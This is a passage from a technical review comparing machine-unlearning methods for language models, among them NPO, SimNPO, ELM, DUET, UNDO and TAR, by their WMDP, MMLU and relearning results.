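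NPO also measures forgetting by distance from the original model, regardless of how well that model knew the text. To test the effect, Fan, Liu and colleagues prepared a model that had memorised half of the forget set and barely knew the other half. After NPO, forget quality was 0.00 on the memorised half and 0.47 on the other. After SimNPO, it was 0.70 on both halves.

Simply deleting π_ref from the weight would leave a constant, which is gradient ascent again. Fan, Liu and colleagues instead borrow from SimPO, a preference method with no reference model, and replace the log ratio with the text's average log-probability per token:

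$$\ell_{\text{SimNPO}} = -\frac{2}{\beta} \log \sigma\!\left(-\frac{\beta}{|y|} \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) - \gamma\right)$$

Here |y| is the number of tokens in the text. The margin γ demands stronger forgetting, but they normally set it to 0 because larger values reduce general ability. With γ at 0, and writing p for the typical probability of one token (the geometric mean over the text), the gradient becomes:

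$$\nabla_\theta\, \ell_{\text{SimNPO}} = \frac{2 p^{\beta}}{1 + p^{\beta}} \cdot \frac{1}{|y|} \cdot \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x), \qquad p = \pi_\theta(y \mid x)^{1/|y|}$$

The first factor now depends on how likely the text still is. With β at 1, it starts at 0.95 for a memorised passage whose tokens have a typical probability of 0.9, and at 0.18 for a barely known passage with a typical probability of 0.1. NPO would start both at 1. Dividing by |y| keeps a long text from counting for more than a short one because it adds up gradients from more tokens.

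On TOFU, SimNPO had a forget quality of 0.99 when removing 5% of the authors, compared with 0.79 for NPO, and their general ability was nearly equal (0.58 and 0.57). When removing 10%, SimNPO scored higher on both forget quality (0.45 against 0.29) and general ability (0.62 against 0.55). Length normalisation seems to explain some of the gain, because adding it to GradDiff also improved forget quality considerably.

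### The first WMDP scores for NPO and SimNPO

Fan, Liu and colleagues found no public code for running NPO on WMDP, so they adapted their TOFU code. They used Zephyr-7B, with biosecurity texts as the forget set and unrelated plain text as the retain set. The retain loss was the ordinary prediction loss, with λ fixed at 5. They trained both methods for 125 steps and searched over the learning rate and β. They report the share of biology questions the model gets wrong, which the table below converts into accuracy. All figures are percentages.

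| Zephyr-7B | Biology | MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 65 | 59 |
| + RMU | 32 | 57 |
| + NPO | 26 | 44 |
| + SimNPO | 26 | 48 |

NPO and SimNPO both lowered WMDP biology accuracy almost to the 25% guessing level, while RMU stopped seven points above it. But they lowered MMLU accuracy far more than RMU did. Guessing would also score about 25 on MMLU, so the original model's 59 was 34 points above chance. NPO lost 15 of those points, SimNPO lost 11, and RMU lost 2.

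The methods did not reach the same level of forgetting, so some of RMU's advantage on MMLU could come from having removed less. That probably explains only a small part of the advantage, because in Dang and colleagues' run on the same model, Adaptive RMU scored slightly lower on biology and lost much less MMLU accuracy. The comparison between SimNPO and NPO is better controlled, since both had the same biology score, but SimNPO's advantage is only four points on one model. Both methods may also have done better with a retain weight λ other than 5. On TOFU, Zhang and colleagues found that raising the retain weight to 2 improved both forget quality and general ability, but raising it from 2 to 5 made forget quality worse.

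Fan, Liu and colleagues explain the lower MMLU scores of NPO and SimNPO by noting that these methods change the whole model, while RMU changes only layers 5, 6 and 7. This is plausible, but testing it would require running NPO on only those three layers. They also concede that both methods unlearn by driving the model away from its original state, so some loss of ability is unavoidable, especially when the aim is to remove a whole capability, as on WMDP.

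Fan, Wang and colleagues found a similar pattern on Llama-3-8B-Instruct. NPO and RMU lowered WMDP accuracy to 28% and 27%, but MMLU accuracy was 46% after NPO and 60% after RMU. Chongyu Fan is the first author of both papers, so the second is not an independent check on the first. NPO's scores also vary between papers. The entailment score fell from 0.70 to 0.02 after NPO and to 0.00 after SimNPO, partly because these models often produce garbled text.

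### Scientific papers and question-and-answer pairs

NPO performed well on TOFU but reduced general capability far more on WMDP. One likely reason is the form of the forget set, though the evidence is indirect. A direct test would train with the same loss once on WMDP's scientific papers and once on a question-and-answer version of them.

In TOFU, the loss applies only to the answer, which is short and mostly made up of the fact to remove. With a scientific paper, the loss applies to the whole passage, and most of its tokens are ordinary English, standard phrases or general biology. Lowering the probability of the passage makes all of these less likely, along with the hazardous details.

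The retain set can correct for this if it has the same form as the forget set. In TOFU, it has the same kind of questions about other authors. Zhang and colleagues conjecture that it helps the model keep its answer templates and sentence structure while the NPO term removes the specific facts. Their unlearned models gave fluent wrong answers in the expected format. On WMDP, the usual retain text is unrelated to biology, so it does little to preserve normal scientific writing. Using biology papers instead might help, although Li and colleagues found with RMU that training on closely related retain text restored the knowledge they were trying to remove.

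NPO's effect also depends on text length. The ratio r compares the probabilities of whole texts, so small changes per token multiply. If β is 0.1 and training has made every token 10% less likely than in the original model, the NPO weight is 0.95 for a ten-token answer and 0.22 for a 200-token passage. The passage still has over four times the total effect on the model, because it adds up gradients from twenty times as many tokens. A rough calculation by Fan, Liu and colleagues also finds that NPO unlearns long texts faster than short ones. On TOFU, NPO's forget quality was 0.81 on the longer half of the answers and 0.58 on the shorter half.

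SimNPO removes this dependence on length, but that may matter less for WMDP than for TOFU. If a team cuts the papers into pieces of about equal length, dividing by length rescales every piece by about the same amount. SimNPO then differs from NPO mainly in having no reference model, and this similarity could be why the two had the same biology score.

### Training the model to refuse: DPO and IDK+AP

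Refusal methods can't use scientific papers as they stand, because they need a question for the model to refuse. In the simplest one, IDK ("I don't know"), the forget loss is the ordinary prediction loss on a refusal:

$$\ell_{\text{IDK}} = -\log \pi_\theta(y_{\text{refusal}} \mid x)$$

Here x is a question from the forget set. DPO uses the preference loss given above, with the refusal as the preferred reply y_w and the correct answer as the rejected reply y_l. Training makes the refusal more likely and the answer less likely, whereas NPO has no preferred reply to train toward.

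IDK+AP adds an answer-preservation loss to the IDK loss. This preference loss, similar to DPO's, treats the normal answer as the preferred reply on retain questions, to stop the model from refusing everything. Zhang and colleagues found on TOFU that models trained with IDK or DPO tended to answer "I don't know" even to commonsense questions.

To run the refusal methods on WMDP, Fan, Wang and colleagues had GPT-4o rewrite the plain-text forget set as question-and-answer pairs, so these methods trained on different material from GradDiff, NPO and RMU. The pairs are closer in form to the test, and the biology corpus includes papers that the WMDP questions came from, so one might expect the rewritten set to give the refusal methods an advantage.

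Refusal methods such as DPO and IDK+AP lowered multiple-choice accuracy less than the other families did, probably because a model can learn to refuse in conversation without changing which of the four letters it ranks highest. They had more effect on free-text answers. On Llama-3-8B-Instruct, the entailment score fell from 0.70 to 0.24 after DPO and to 0.07 after IDK+AP, compared with 0.16 after RMU. The paper's text names DPO as the best refusal method on this measure, but its table gives IDK+AP the lower score. A refusal doesn't contain the correct answer, so the entailment score falls whether the model has lost the knowledge or only declines to share it.

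IDK+AP kept much less general ability than DPO. Fan, Wang and colleagues attribute this to the IDK loss, which keeps raising the probability of the refusal, while DPO only trains the model to prefer the refusal to the answer. They tested this by training with DPO for a few epochs before switching to IDK+AP. The model kept more of its general ability and the unlearning remained effective, which fits the explanation, though they tried it only on this pair of methods.

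## What do distillation methods achieve on WMDP?

DPO and IDK+AP train a model towards a refusal that someone has written out. Distillation gives the model a full set of probabilities to copy. In ordinary distillation, a student model learns to reproduce the probability that a teacher model gives to every possible next token, and developers often use it to transfer the ability of a large model to a smaller one. The loss for one token is the cross-entropy between the two sets of probabilities:

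$$\ell_{\text{distil}} = -\sum_{v} p_{\text{teacher}}(v)\,\log p_{\text{student}}(v)$$

The sum runs over every token v in the vocabulary, and the loss is lowest when the student's probabilities equal the teacher's. In unlearning, the teacher is a model that lacks the hazardous knowledge or behaves as if it lacks it. Training therefore has a definite end point, unlike gradient ascent. SCRUB also uses a teacher, but it pushes the student away from the teacher on the forget set, so it has no end point there.

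Few developers have a version of their model that was not trained on the hazardous text, so most distillation methods derive the teacher from the model itself.

### UNDIAL: lowering one logit

Yijiang River Dong and colleagues make their teacher by editing the model's own predictions. In *UNDIAL* (2024), they run the original model on a forget text and subtract a constant γ from the logit of the token that actually comes next. A softmax, the function that turns logits into probabilities, then gives the target for the student. If the original model gave the true next token a probability of p, the target probability is:

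$$\tilde{p} = \frac{p\,e^{-\gamma}}{1 - p + p\,e^{-\gamma}}$$

For a token with an original probability of 0.9, the target probability is 0.31 when γ is 3 and 0.06 when γ is 5. The other tokens share the freed probability in proportion to their original probabilities. NPO slows as the model forgets but never quite stops, whereas UNDIAL has a fixed target, which the *UNDIAL* paper credits with preventing the collapse that long training can cause.

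The distillation target has two weaknesses when the corpus consists of scientific papers. It lowers the logit of every token in a passage by the same amount, even for ordinary words, and it can move probability from a technical term to a synonym that conveys the same fact.

UNDIAL appeared a month before WMDP, and later teams have mostly used it as a baseline. Tang and Khanna (2026), in *Contrastive Representation Shaping for LLM Unlearning*, ran it with four other methods on benchmarks including WMDP. Adding a loss that separates the activations for forget and retain texts improved their combined score for every method on every benchmark, which suggests that UNDIAL alone does not fully separate them. Zhong, Yang and Zhu (2026), in *DUET*, tested UNDIAL on a different task, removing knowledge of the Harry Potter books from the small model Llama-3.2-3B. The overlap between the model's answers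 and the correct ones fell only from 32.1 to 28.2, while MMLU fell from 61.5 to 58.1.

### ELM: the same model as a novice

Gandikota, Feucht and colleagues (2024), in *Erasing Conceptual Knowledge from Language Models*, construct a teacher from two prompts. One presents a text as the work of an expert in the hazardous field, and the other as the work of a novice. The idea resembles CUT, RMU's predecessor, which used the difference between novice and expert activations. Their method, Erasure of Language Memory (ELM), uses the difference in output probabilities:

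$$P_{\text{erased}}(x_t) \;\propto\; P(x_t)\left(\frac{P(x_t \mid \text{novice})}{P(x_t \mid \text{expert})}\right)^{\eta}$$

The frozen original model computes every probability on the right-hand side, also conditioning on the preceding text. By Bayes' rule, the fraction measures how much more the model associates a token with a novice than with an expert. It raises the probability of tokens typical of a novice and lowers that of tokens typical of an expert, with the exponent η setting how strongly.

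Gandikota and colleagues set η to 500, so a token that is only 1% more likely under the novice prompt than under the expert prompt has its probability multiplied by 1.01⁵⁰⁰, or about 145, before rescaling. The target therefore depends much more on how novices and experts differ than on what makes a good sentence.

ELM trains on a weighted sum of three losses:

$$\mathcal{L} = \lambda_1 \mathcal{L}_{\text{erase}} + \lambda_2 \mathcal{L}_{\text{retain}} + \lambda_3 \mathcal{L}_{\text{fluency}}$$

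The erase loss is the cross-entropy between the student's predictions on hazardous text and P_erased. The retain loss is the cross-entropy between the student's and the original model's predictions on unrelated text. The fluency loss trains the student to predict each token of a continuation sampled from the modified distribution after a hazardous prompt. Each continuation follows a stock sentence describing the subject as harmful and proposing a change of topic. ELM therefore partly trains the model to deflect, so the model's fluent replies are closer to refusals than the method's name suggests.

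Gandikota and colleagues trained only LoRA adapters in layers 4 to 7 of Zephyr-7B. Training the full weights instead lowered biology accuracy from 29.7% to 25.4%, but it also lowered MMLU accuracy from 56.6% to 45.2%.

They compared ELM with RMU and RepNoise, a method from Domenic Rosati and colleagues that drives activations on harmful text towards random noise. To measure fluency, they had each model write up to 500 tokens in reply to WMDP questions, then calculated how poorly a separate model, Llama-3.1-8B, predicted that text. They call this reverse perplexity, and lower is better.

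| Model and method | Biology | Cybersecurity | MMLU | MT-Bench | Reverse perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr-7B, original | 64.4 | 44.3 | 58.5 | 7.3 | 6.0 |
| + RMU | 30.5 | 27.3 | 57.5 | 7.2 | 24.8 |
| + RepNoise | 29.7 | 37.7 | 53.3 | 6.6 | 25.0 |
| + ELM | 29.7 | 27.2 | 56.6 | 7.1 | 10.9 |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct, original | 71.3 | 46.7 | 63.7 | 7.8 | 3.6 |
| + RMU | 46.2 | 31.9 | 56.5 | 7.4 | 3.0 |
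| + RepNoise | 59.9 | 44.1 | 60.1 | 6.7 | 3.5 |
| + ELM | 32.2 | 27.2 | 61.6 | 7.7 | 7.4 |
| Qwen2.5-32B, original | 82.7 | 61.8 | 80.8 | 8.1 | 3.2 |
| + ELM | 33.1 | 27.1 | 78.4 | 7.9 | 4.8 |
| Llama-3-70B, original | 82.4 | 54.8 | 77.7 | 7.6 | 2.8 |
| + ELM | 33.7 | 28.2 | 75.2 | 7.2 | 4.8 |

On Zephyr-7B, ELM and RMU are less than a point apart on forgetting and general ability, but ELM is more fluent. On Llama-3-8B-Instruct, ELM is ahead by 14 points in biology and 5 on MMLU, but the RMU baseline was probably badly tuned. Gandikota and colleagues used the best RMU settings from a search on the Llama-3-8B base model and kept the constant c at 6.5 throughout, which Dang and colleagues found too small for some layers. Fan, Wang and colleagues' RMU run on Llama-3-8B-Instruct came much closer to the guessing level and had a higher MMLU score.

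ELM is more consistent across models. Gandikota and colleagues also tried it on Mistral-7B and the Llama-3-8B base model. Across all six models, the biology score ended between 28.7 and 33.7, and MMLU fell by 1.9 to 4.9 points. In their run, RMU lowered Mistral-7B's MMLU score from 59.7 to 27.1, which is close to random guessing.

Low reverse perplexity is weaker evidence of fluency than it looks, because repetitive text is easy to predict. On Llama-3-8B-Instruct, RMU's reverse perplexity (3.0) was lower than the original model's (3.6). A variant of ELM with random targets for the erase and fluency losses scored 9.5, better than the full method's 11.0, even though the paper's sample of the variant's output repeats a single word with rising numbers.

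Other variants show what each loss contributes on Zephyr-7B. Without the retain loss, biology accuracy fell to 24.3, but MMLU fell to 23.6 and MT-Bench to 1.2, so the model had lost its general abilities too. Without the fluency loss, biology accuracy was slightly lower than with all the losses (27.6 against 29.7), but reverse perplexity rose to 29.8 and the model wrote gibberish about the erased subjects. Qwen2.5-32B and Llama-3-70B did about as well without the fluency loss as with it. Gandikota and colleagues think this is because larger models distinguish novice from expert text more precisely.

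Gandikota and colleagues also looked for knowledge that the scores might miss. Linear probes on ELM's activations did little better than chance at any layer. Activations on hazardous text returned to their usual size by the middle layers, while after RMU they stayed abnormal throughout. But when they fine-tuned the unlearned model, biology accuracy rose from 29.7% to 42.2%, recovering over a third of what it had lost. Cybersecurity accuracy rose only from 27.2% to 29.4%. They conclude that relearning is possible but harder, though they report just one test.

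### DUET: the same model under instructions to refuse

Zhong and colleagues also use a prompted copy of the model as the teacher, but their prompt tells it to refuse. For biology, the instruction covers biological weapons, dangerous pathogens and anything that could harm public health. For cybersecurity, it covers every question about computer security. The student sees the same questions without the instruction and learns to respond as the teacher does:

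$$\ell_{\text{DUET}}(x) = \sum_{k \in \text{top } K} \text{Huber}\big(g_\theta^{k}(x),\; g_{\text{ref}}^{k}(\text{instruction} + x)\big)$$

Here g is the logit for token k at the first position of the reply, and the sum covers the 1,000 tokens that the teacher ranks highest. The Huber loss is quadratic for small differences and linear for large ones, so a few extreme logits can't dominate the loss. DUET uses the same loss for ordinary questions, assuming that the teacher will ignore an instruction that doesn't apply to them, so it needs no separate retain coefficient.

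DUET needs very little data and no answers to the hazardous questions. Zhong and colleagues trained on 200 generated questions for each hazardous field and used 100 question-and-answer pairs as the retain set. They trained a separate Zephyr-7B model for each field, so there are two MMLU columns below. All figures are percentages.

| Method | Biology | Cybersecurity | MMLU after biology | MMLU after cybersecurity |
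|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr-7B, original | 63.70 | 43.68 | 58.12 | 58.12 |
| Gradient ascent | 24.65 | 33.77 | 25.25 | 48.79 |
| Gradient ascent + retain | 62.77 | 40.36 | 57.29 | 59.82 |
| NPO | 62.69 | 36.89 | 56.88 | 55.34 |
| NPO + retain | 63.16 | 39.61 | 57.57 | 57.11 |
| SimNPO | 27.10 | 34.22 | 47.37 | 54.25 |
| FLAT | 25.61 | 24.51 | 27.16 | 23.24 |
| RMU, no retain set | 25.84 | 24.61 | 25.50 | 25.50 |
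| RMU + retain | 31.89 | 26.93 | 57.18 | 57.81 |
| Refusal training + retain | 64.81 | 40.92 | 60.39 | 60.63 |
| DUET | 29.40 | 26.60 | 60.63 | 60.65 |

FLAT trains the model away from hazardous answers and towards a template reply. It lowered accuracy on WMDP's biology questions to the level of guessing, but MMLU accuracy fell to that level too, as it did with gradient ascent and with RMU without a retain set.

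Of the methods in the table, only DUET and RMU with a retain set remove most of the measured knowledge and keep MMLU near its starting value. DUET's 2.5-point lead over RMU in biology could be chance, because Zhong and colleagues scored WMDP on samples of 500 questions, which gives a margin of error of about four points either way. Its 3.5-point lead on MMLU is less likely to be chance. The NPO rows are a poor guide to how well NPO works, because NPO barely changed biology accuracy here but lowered it to 26% on the same model in Fan, Liu and colleagues' run. Their SimNPO result is close to the one in the table.

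DUET's low biology score is surprising for a method that teaches refusal, since refusal training left the biology score at 64.8 here. DUET copies the logits of 1,000 tokens, possibly including the four answer letters, so it may change the letters' ranking where refusal training does not. The table lacks a WMDP score for the prompted teacher, which would help test this.

### Why does MMLU rise above the base?

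Zephyr-7B scores about 2.5 points higher on MMLU after DUET than before, and Zhong and colleagues do not explain the gain. MMLU has about 14,000 questions, so a gain this large is unlikely to be luck if they ran the whole test.

Unlearning is unlikely to have caused the rise in MMLU, since refusal training raised it by almost the same amount without removing any biology knowledge. Refusal training and DUET both use the retain questions, so practice with short questions might have helped the model express what it already knew. This practice can't have taught DUET's student many new facts, because the student only learns to copy how the original model behaves when given an instruction. The rise did not appear on Llama-3.2-3B in the Harry Potter task, where the original model scored 61.46 on MMLU, compared with 61.45 after DUET and 60.48 after refusal training.

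DUET's apparent gain on MMLU may come from the base score. Zhong and colleagues describe an MMLU test with five worked examples per prompt, which usually raises a small model's score. But their base scores of 63.70 in biology and 58.12 on MMLU almost exactly match the 63.7 and 58.1 that Li and colleagues obtained without examples. If the base model was tested without examples and the unlearned models with them, the gain would be an artefact. The match could also be a coincidence, and RMU's 57.18 is just as close to Li and colleagues' figure for RMU. Scoring the original model again with the same script would show whether the gain is real. Until then, the safer reading is that DUET preserved the MMLU score without improving it.

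Zhong and colleagues did not test whether fine-tuning restores the knowledge. On the Harry Potter task, an adversarial prompt undid most of the teacher's forgetting but hardly affected DUET, which shows that the student does not depend on the instruction. Jailbreaks still succeeded about 36% of the time.

### Why copying outputs may not be enough

UNDIAL, ELM and DUET all start from the original weights and change what the model outputs. In *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) tested whether this approach could remove knowledge even with a perfect teacher. They trained a small model of about 100 million parameters on equal amounts of English and Korean text, and an "oracle" of the same design on the English text alone. They then trained the bilingual model to copy the oracle's outputs until the two gave nearly identical predictions.

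When both models received further training on Korean, the converted model relearned it much faster than the oracle. A third model, trained from random weights to copy the same oracle, relearned about as slowly as the oracle did. The result was similar when the knowledge to remove was multiplication and division. The models are tiny and the tasks artificial, but the experiment shows that two models can behave alike while one still holds most of what it needs to recover the missing skill, a difference that forget accuracy does not measure.

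This matters for any method that distils into the original model. *Can Native Safety Travel?* (2026), for example, uses a teacher from a project that filtered hazardous text out of the pretraining data, and distils it into Zephyr-7B using prompts from the WMDP biology corpus. The teacher was not trained on the filtered text, but the student starts with Zephyr's weights, which may still contain hazardous knowledge. The evaluation therefore compares the student with RMU both before and after further fine-tuning.

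### UNDO: damage the weights, then repair them

Lee and colleagues call their remedy Unlearn-Noise-Distill-on-Outputs (UNDO). They first apply an ordinary unlearning method to get a model that no longer shows the hazardous knowledge. This suppressed model is the teacher. They then make the student by damaging a copy of it:

$$\theta_{\text{student}} = (1-\alpha)\,\theta_{\text{suppressed}} + \alpha\beta N$$

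N is random noise of the kind used to initialise a new network, α sets how far to shrink the old weights, and β scales the noise. When α is 0, the weights don't change, and when α and β are both 1, the student starts from scratch. The damaged student then learns to copy the teacher's outputs on general text until it regains most of its ability.

Noise should matter because ordinary unlearning makes small changes to weights that still encode the knowledge, and a little fine-tuning can reverse them. Noise weakens everything in the network, wanted or not. The network is then repaired by training it on the teacher's outputs, which don't display the hazardous knowledge, so the repair should do little to restore it. More noise should give more protection and require more repair, and Lee and colleagues found this in their small models. At the strongest settings, models treated with UNDO resisted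 relearning about as well as models retrained on filtered data, and UNDO used 60–80% of the computation that retraining needed.

The WMDP experiments used Gemma-2-2B, an open Google model with about 2 billion parameters. The researchers first suppressed the knowledge with either RMU or MaxEnt, which trains the model to spread its probability evenly over all tokens on hazardous text. RMU's usual mix of papers and Wikitext worked badly, especially in biology and for methods other than RMU. The researchers suspected that the models were learning to distinguish the two kinds of document, so they had another model rewrite the corpora as questions and answers. The poor results with the original mix fit NPO's difficulty with scientific papers, but the experiments were not a controlled test of it.

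The WMDP version of UNDO uses α = 0.25 and β = 0, so it adds no noise and multiplies every weight by 0.75. Shrinking alone destroys no information, since dividing by 0.75 would restore the weights exactly. Any lasting removal must happen during the repair, when training changes the shrunken weights. This makes the WMDP experiment a weaker test of the idea than the method's name suggests.

Across four runs with different random seeds, UNDO slowed relearning in both biology and cybersecurity, whether the teacher came from RMU or MaxEnt. The test was fairly demanding, because Lee and colleagues tried several kinds of further fine-tuning and kept the most effective one for each method. But UNDO lowered MMLU by 4.88% on average, which probably means percentage points, since a separate table gives MMLU as 55% before UNDO and 49% after. After accounting for this loss, Lee and colleagues found that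 UNDO's trade-off between general ability and resistance to relearning was about the same as that of the competing methods.

The paper attributes the poor MMLU recovery to the limited repair budget. MMLU recovered only to 37% with α at 0.35, and it stayed at 25%, the guessing level, with α at 0.6, the value that worked in the small models. Each WMDP run distilled on 300 million tokens and took about seven hours on one H200, a high-end Nvidia chip. That is far more than the roughly one million tokens used for the initial unlearning, but only 0.015% of the 2 trillion tokens in Gemma's original training.

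In the small models, repair at an α of 0.6 used 20% to 35% of the original training text. The same share for Gemma-2-2B would be 400 to 700 billion tokens, which would take one to two years to process on a single H200 at the speed of the WMDP runs. A large developer could afford that for a model of this size, but larger models would cost more. Lee and colleagues argue that the extra cost is small for developers who already plan to distil a model into a smaller one, since they need only unlearn the teacher first. Their WMDP experiment doesn't test that case, because its students all began with the teacher's weights.

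## What does training against tampering cost?

UNDO shrinks a model's old weights and then retrains it, in an attempt to make unlearning last. Other methods change the unlearning objective so that forget accuracy stays low when someone fine-tunes the model later. Lasting unlearning matters most for open models, which anyone can train further.

Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2024), in *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, measured how well unlearning survives fine-tuning on Llama-3-8B-Instruct. RMU lowered the model's biology accuracy from 70.5% to 31.2%, but after further fine-tuning it averaged 64.9%. A method's lasting suppression is the original accuracy minus the accuracy after fine-tuning, which for RMU was only 5.6 of the 39.3 points it had removed. Dividing the MMLU points a method loses by its lasting suppression gives a rough measure of how much general knowledge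 the model loses per point of lasting suppression.

### Disturbing the activations: RMU+LAT

Latent adversarial training (LAT) rests on the suspicion that fine-tuning mostly suppresses a model's abilities without removing them. If so, a small change inside the model could bring them back. Sheshadri, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs*, search for such changes during unlearning and train the model to forget in spite of them. Combined with RMU, each step on hazardous text solves two problems:

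$$\delta^{*} = \arg\min_{\lVert\delta\rVert_2 \le \epsilon} \big[-\log \pi_\theta(x;\, \delta)\big] \qquad\quad \ell_{\text{forget}} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{t \in x} \lVert h_\theta(t;\, \delta^{*}) - c\,u \rVert_2^2$$

Here δ is a change added to the activations just before the RMU layer, and ε limits its size. The first problem finds the δ that most helps the model predict the hazardous text x. The second is RMU's usual forget loss, computed with that δ added. The retain loss stays the same and uses ordinary text without δ.

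Sheshadri and colleagues tested RMU combined with LAT on Zephyr-7B, using three random seeds. After brief further fine-tuning, biology accuracy was 50.3% for RMU and 43.0% for RMU+LAT, while cybersecurity accuracy was 35.0% for RMU and 31.0% for RMU+LAT. Adding LAT lowered scores by 1.2 points on MMLU and 2.1 points on AGIEval, a collection of human exam questions.

The difference between the two biology scores could be chance, since their standard errors are 5.8 and 7.4 points. In cybersecurity, RMU+LAT started lower than RMU, at 24.4% compared with 28.4%, and both models then regained 6.6 points. LAT deepened unlearning there, but there was no sign that it slowed recovery.

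Sheshadri and colleagues summarise durability as the share of lost accuracy that returns, which averaged 74.7% without LAT and 59.9% with it. For the same number of points regained, this share is smaller when unlearning removed more accuracy. In cybersecurity, 6.6 points returned with both RMU and RMU+LAT, which was 45% of the accuracy RMU removed and 35% of the accuracy RMU+LAT removed.

LAT helped gradient ascent more clearly. With LAT, biology accuracy was 26.9% instead of 37.4% after unlearning, and 55.4% instead of 63.0% after fine-tuning. The original model scored 62.5%, so fine-tuning fully restored biology accuracy when gradient ascent was used without LAT.

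### Disturbing the weights: NPO+SAM

Fine-tuning changes a model's weights, so Fan, Jia and colleagues apply the disturbance to the weights instead. They add sharpness-aware minimization (SAM), a general training technique, to NPO's forget loss:

$$\min_\theta \; \max_{\lVert\delta\rVert_2 \le \rho} \ell_{\text{forget}}(\theta + \delta) + \lambda\,\ell_{\text{retain}}(\theta)$$

The inner maximum is the worst forget loss within a distance ρ of the current weights. Finding it exactly would be expensive, but for small ρ the worst direction is approximately the gradient of the forget loss. The objective then simplifies:

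$$\ell_{\text{SAM}}(\theta) \approx \ell_{\text{forget}}(\theta) + \rho\,\lVert \nabla_\theta\, \ell_{\text{forget}}(\theta) \rVert_2$$

The second term penalises steepness in the loss around the unlearned model, because where the loss is steep, a small change to the weights can undo the unlearning. Undoing it takes a larger change where the loss is flat. Each training step computes the forget gradient twice, once to find the disturbance to the weights and again at the disturbed weights.

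Fan, Jia and colleagues added SAM to three unlearning methods on Zephyr-7B and tested the resulting models on biology questions. The table shows accuracy, converted from the share of wrong answers they report. All figures are percentages, and the last column gives the range over the two heaviest fine-tuning tests.

| Zephyr-7B | MMLU | Biology after unlearning | After the lightest fine-tuning | After the heaviest |
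|---|---|---|---|---|
| NPO | 44 | 26 | 43 | 63 |
| NPO+SAM | 42 | 26 | 30 | 41–55 |
| GradDiff | 43 | 27 | 55 | 64 |
| GradDiff+SAM | 46 | 28 | 35 | 47–56 |
| RMU | 57 | 34 | 61 | 64 |
| RMU+SAM | 57 | 34 | 58 | 59–60 |

SAM slowed recovery for all three methods and raised forget accuracy before relearning by no more than a point. Under the heaviest relearning tests, models trained with NPO+SAM still regained between 15 and 29 of the 39 points that unlearning had removed, so SAM delays relearning more than it prevents it. Adding SAM had little effect on MMLU, which fell two points for NPO, rose three for GradDiff and did not change for RMU. NPO and GradDiff had already reduced general ability far more than RMU before SAM was added.

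RMU gained least. Fan, Jia and colleagues attribute this to RMU training only layers 5 to 7, while later fine-tuning can change every layer. Their test partly supports this explanation, since applying the disturbance to layers 1 to 7 made RMU more durable than applying it to layers 5 to 7 alone.

Four other ways of smoothing the loss also improved on plain NPO, but none matched SAM overall. Averaging the weights over the course of training kept the most MMLU accuracy, at 46%. It held biology accuracy to 31% in the lightest test, but that accuracy climbed back to 57–60% in the heaviest.

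On MUSE Books, a benchmark for removing the text of the Harry Potter novels, a disturbance of size ρ = 0.001 gave little protection. Raising ρ from 0.01 to 0.1 reduced how much of the text the model could recite after relearning, from 58.4 to 53.0, but it also reduced the score for knowledge the model should have kept, from 35.5 to 23.9.

### Simulating the fine-tuning: TAR

Tampering Attack Resistance (TAR), the method that Tamirisa and colleagues introduced, simulates whole runs of fine-tuning and trains the model so that they fail:

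$$\min_\theta \; \lambda_{\text{TR}}\, \mathbb{E}_{a}\big[\ell_{\text{TR}}(a(\theta))\big] + \lambda_{\text{retain}}\,\ell_{\text{retain}}(\theta)$$

Here a(θ) is the model's weights after a simulated tampering run a, and ℓ_TR, the tamper-resistance loss, is high when that run has brought the knowledge back. The retain loss combines the ordinary prediction loss on general text with a penalty, much like RMU's, on changes to the model's activations on that text.

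Tamirisa and colleagues first apply an ordinary unlearning method, which pushes each hazardous token's activation towards its own random vector. They then run a nested loop. The inner loop fine-tunes the model for 64 steps, mostly on hazardous text, and computes the tamper-resistance loss at several points using text held out from that fine-tuning. The outer loop restores the weights from before the fine-tuning and adjusts them to lower that loss. To avoid differentiating through all 64 steps, it treats the gradients as if they had been computed at the restored weights. The outer loop repeats 750 times.

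Tamirisa and colleagues use ℓ_TR to maximise entropy, which is highest when the model spreads its probability evenly over every possible token. This kept the fine-tuner's loss high throughout the run. Setting ℓ_TR to the negative of the prediction loss also trains the model to raise the loss that the fine-tuner wants to lower. But with that choice, the model learned to make the loss rise sharply only in the first few inner steps, and it was low again soon afterwards.

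They tested the result with up to 26 different fine-tuning set-ups, many of which were not used in training. The MMLU column leaves out subjects related to the removed field. All figures are percentages.

| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | MMLU, other subjects | WMDP after unlearning | WMDP after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biology, original | 67.3 | 70.5 | – |
| + LLMU | 65.5 | 29.9 | 61.3 |
| + RMU | 65.8 | 31.2 | 64.9 |
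| + TAR | 54.7 | 28.1 | 35.2 |
| Cybersecurity, original | 68.2 | 46.4 | – |
| + LLMU | 66.1 | 27.6 | 41.3 |
| + RMU | 66.8 | 29.5 | 42.2 |
| + TAR | 60.7 | 23.6 | 28.6 |
| Chemistry, original | 68.2 | 47.8 | – |
| + LLMU | 67.0 | 30.1 | 44.3 |
| + RMU | 67.6 | 27.5 | 46.0 |
| + TAR | 56.5 | 28.4 | 27.1 |

TAR kept WMDP accuracy within about ten points of guessing in biology and within four in the other two fields, while LLMU and RMU lost most of what they had gained. It also lowered MMLU accuracy by 10.6 points on average, against about one for RMU. (LLMU, which did worst in Li and colleagues' comparison, is close to RMU here, so its poor showing there may owe a lot to its settings.)

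Much of TAR's durability seems to come from the model breaking when someone fine-tunes it on hazardous text. Tamirisa and colleagues acknowledge that where forget accuracy stays low after fine-tuning, general ability is low too. In one biology test, the prediction loss stayed at or above 7 throughout 1,000 steps, so the model gave the typical next token a probability of less than one in a thousand. A model that gives ordinary words such low probabilities has lost more than hazardous knowledge. When the researchers skipped the first phase of training, further fine-tuning lowered average biology accuracy from 47.3% to 35.5%.

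They consider this acceptable because the defender has no reason to care how well a tampered model works. That is fair for attackers, but honest users also end up with a model that works poorly if some hazardous text has slipped into their training data. The model remains trainable on clean data. Fine-tuning the biology version on economics texts raised its accuracy on economics questions from 59.7% to 64.7%, while its WMDP biology accuracy rose only from 28.1% to 30.1%.

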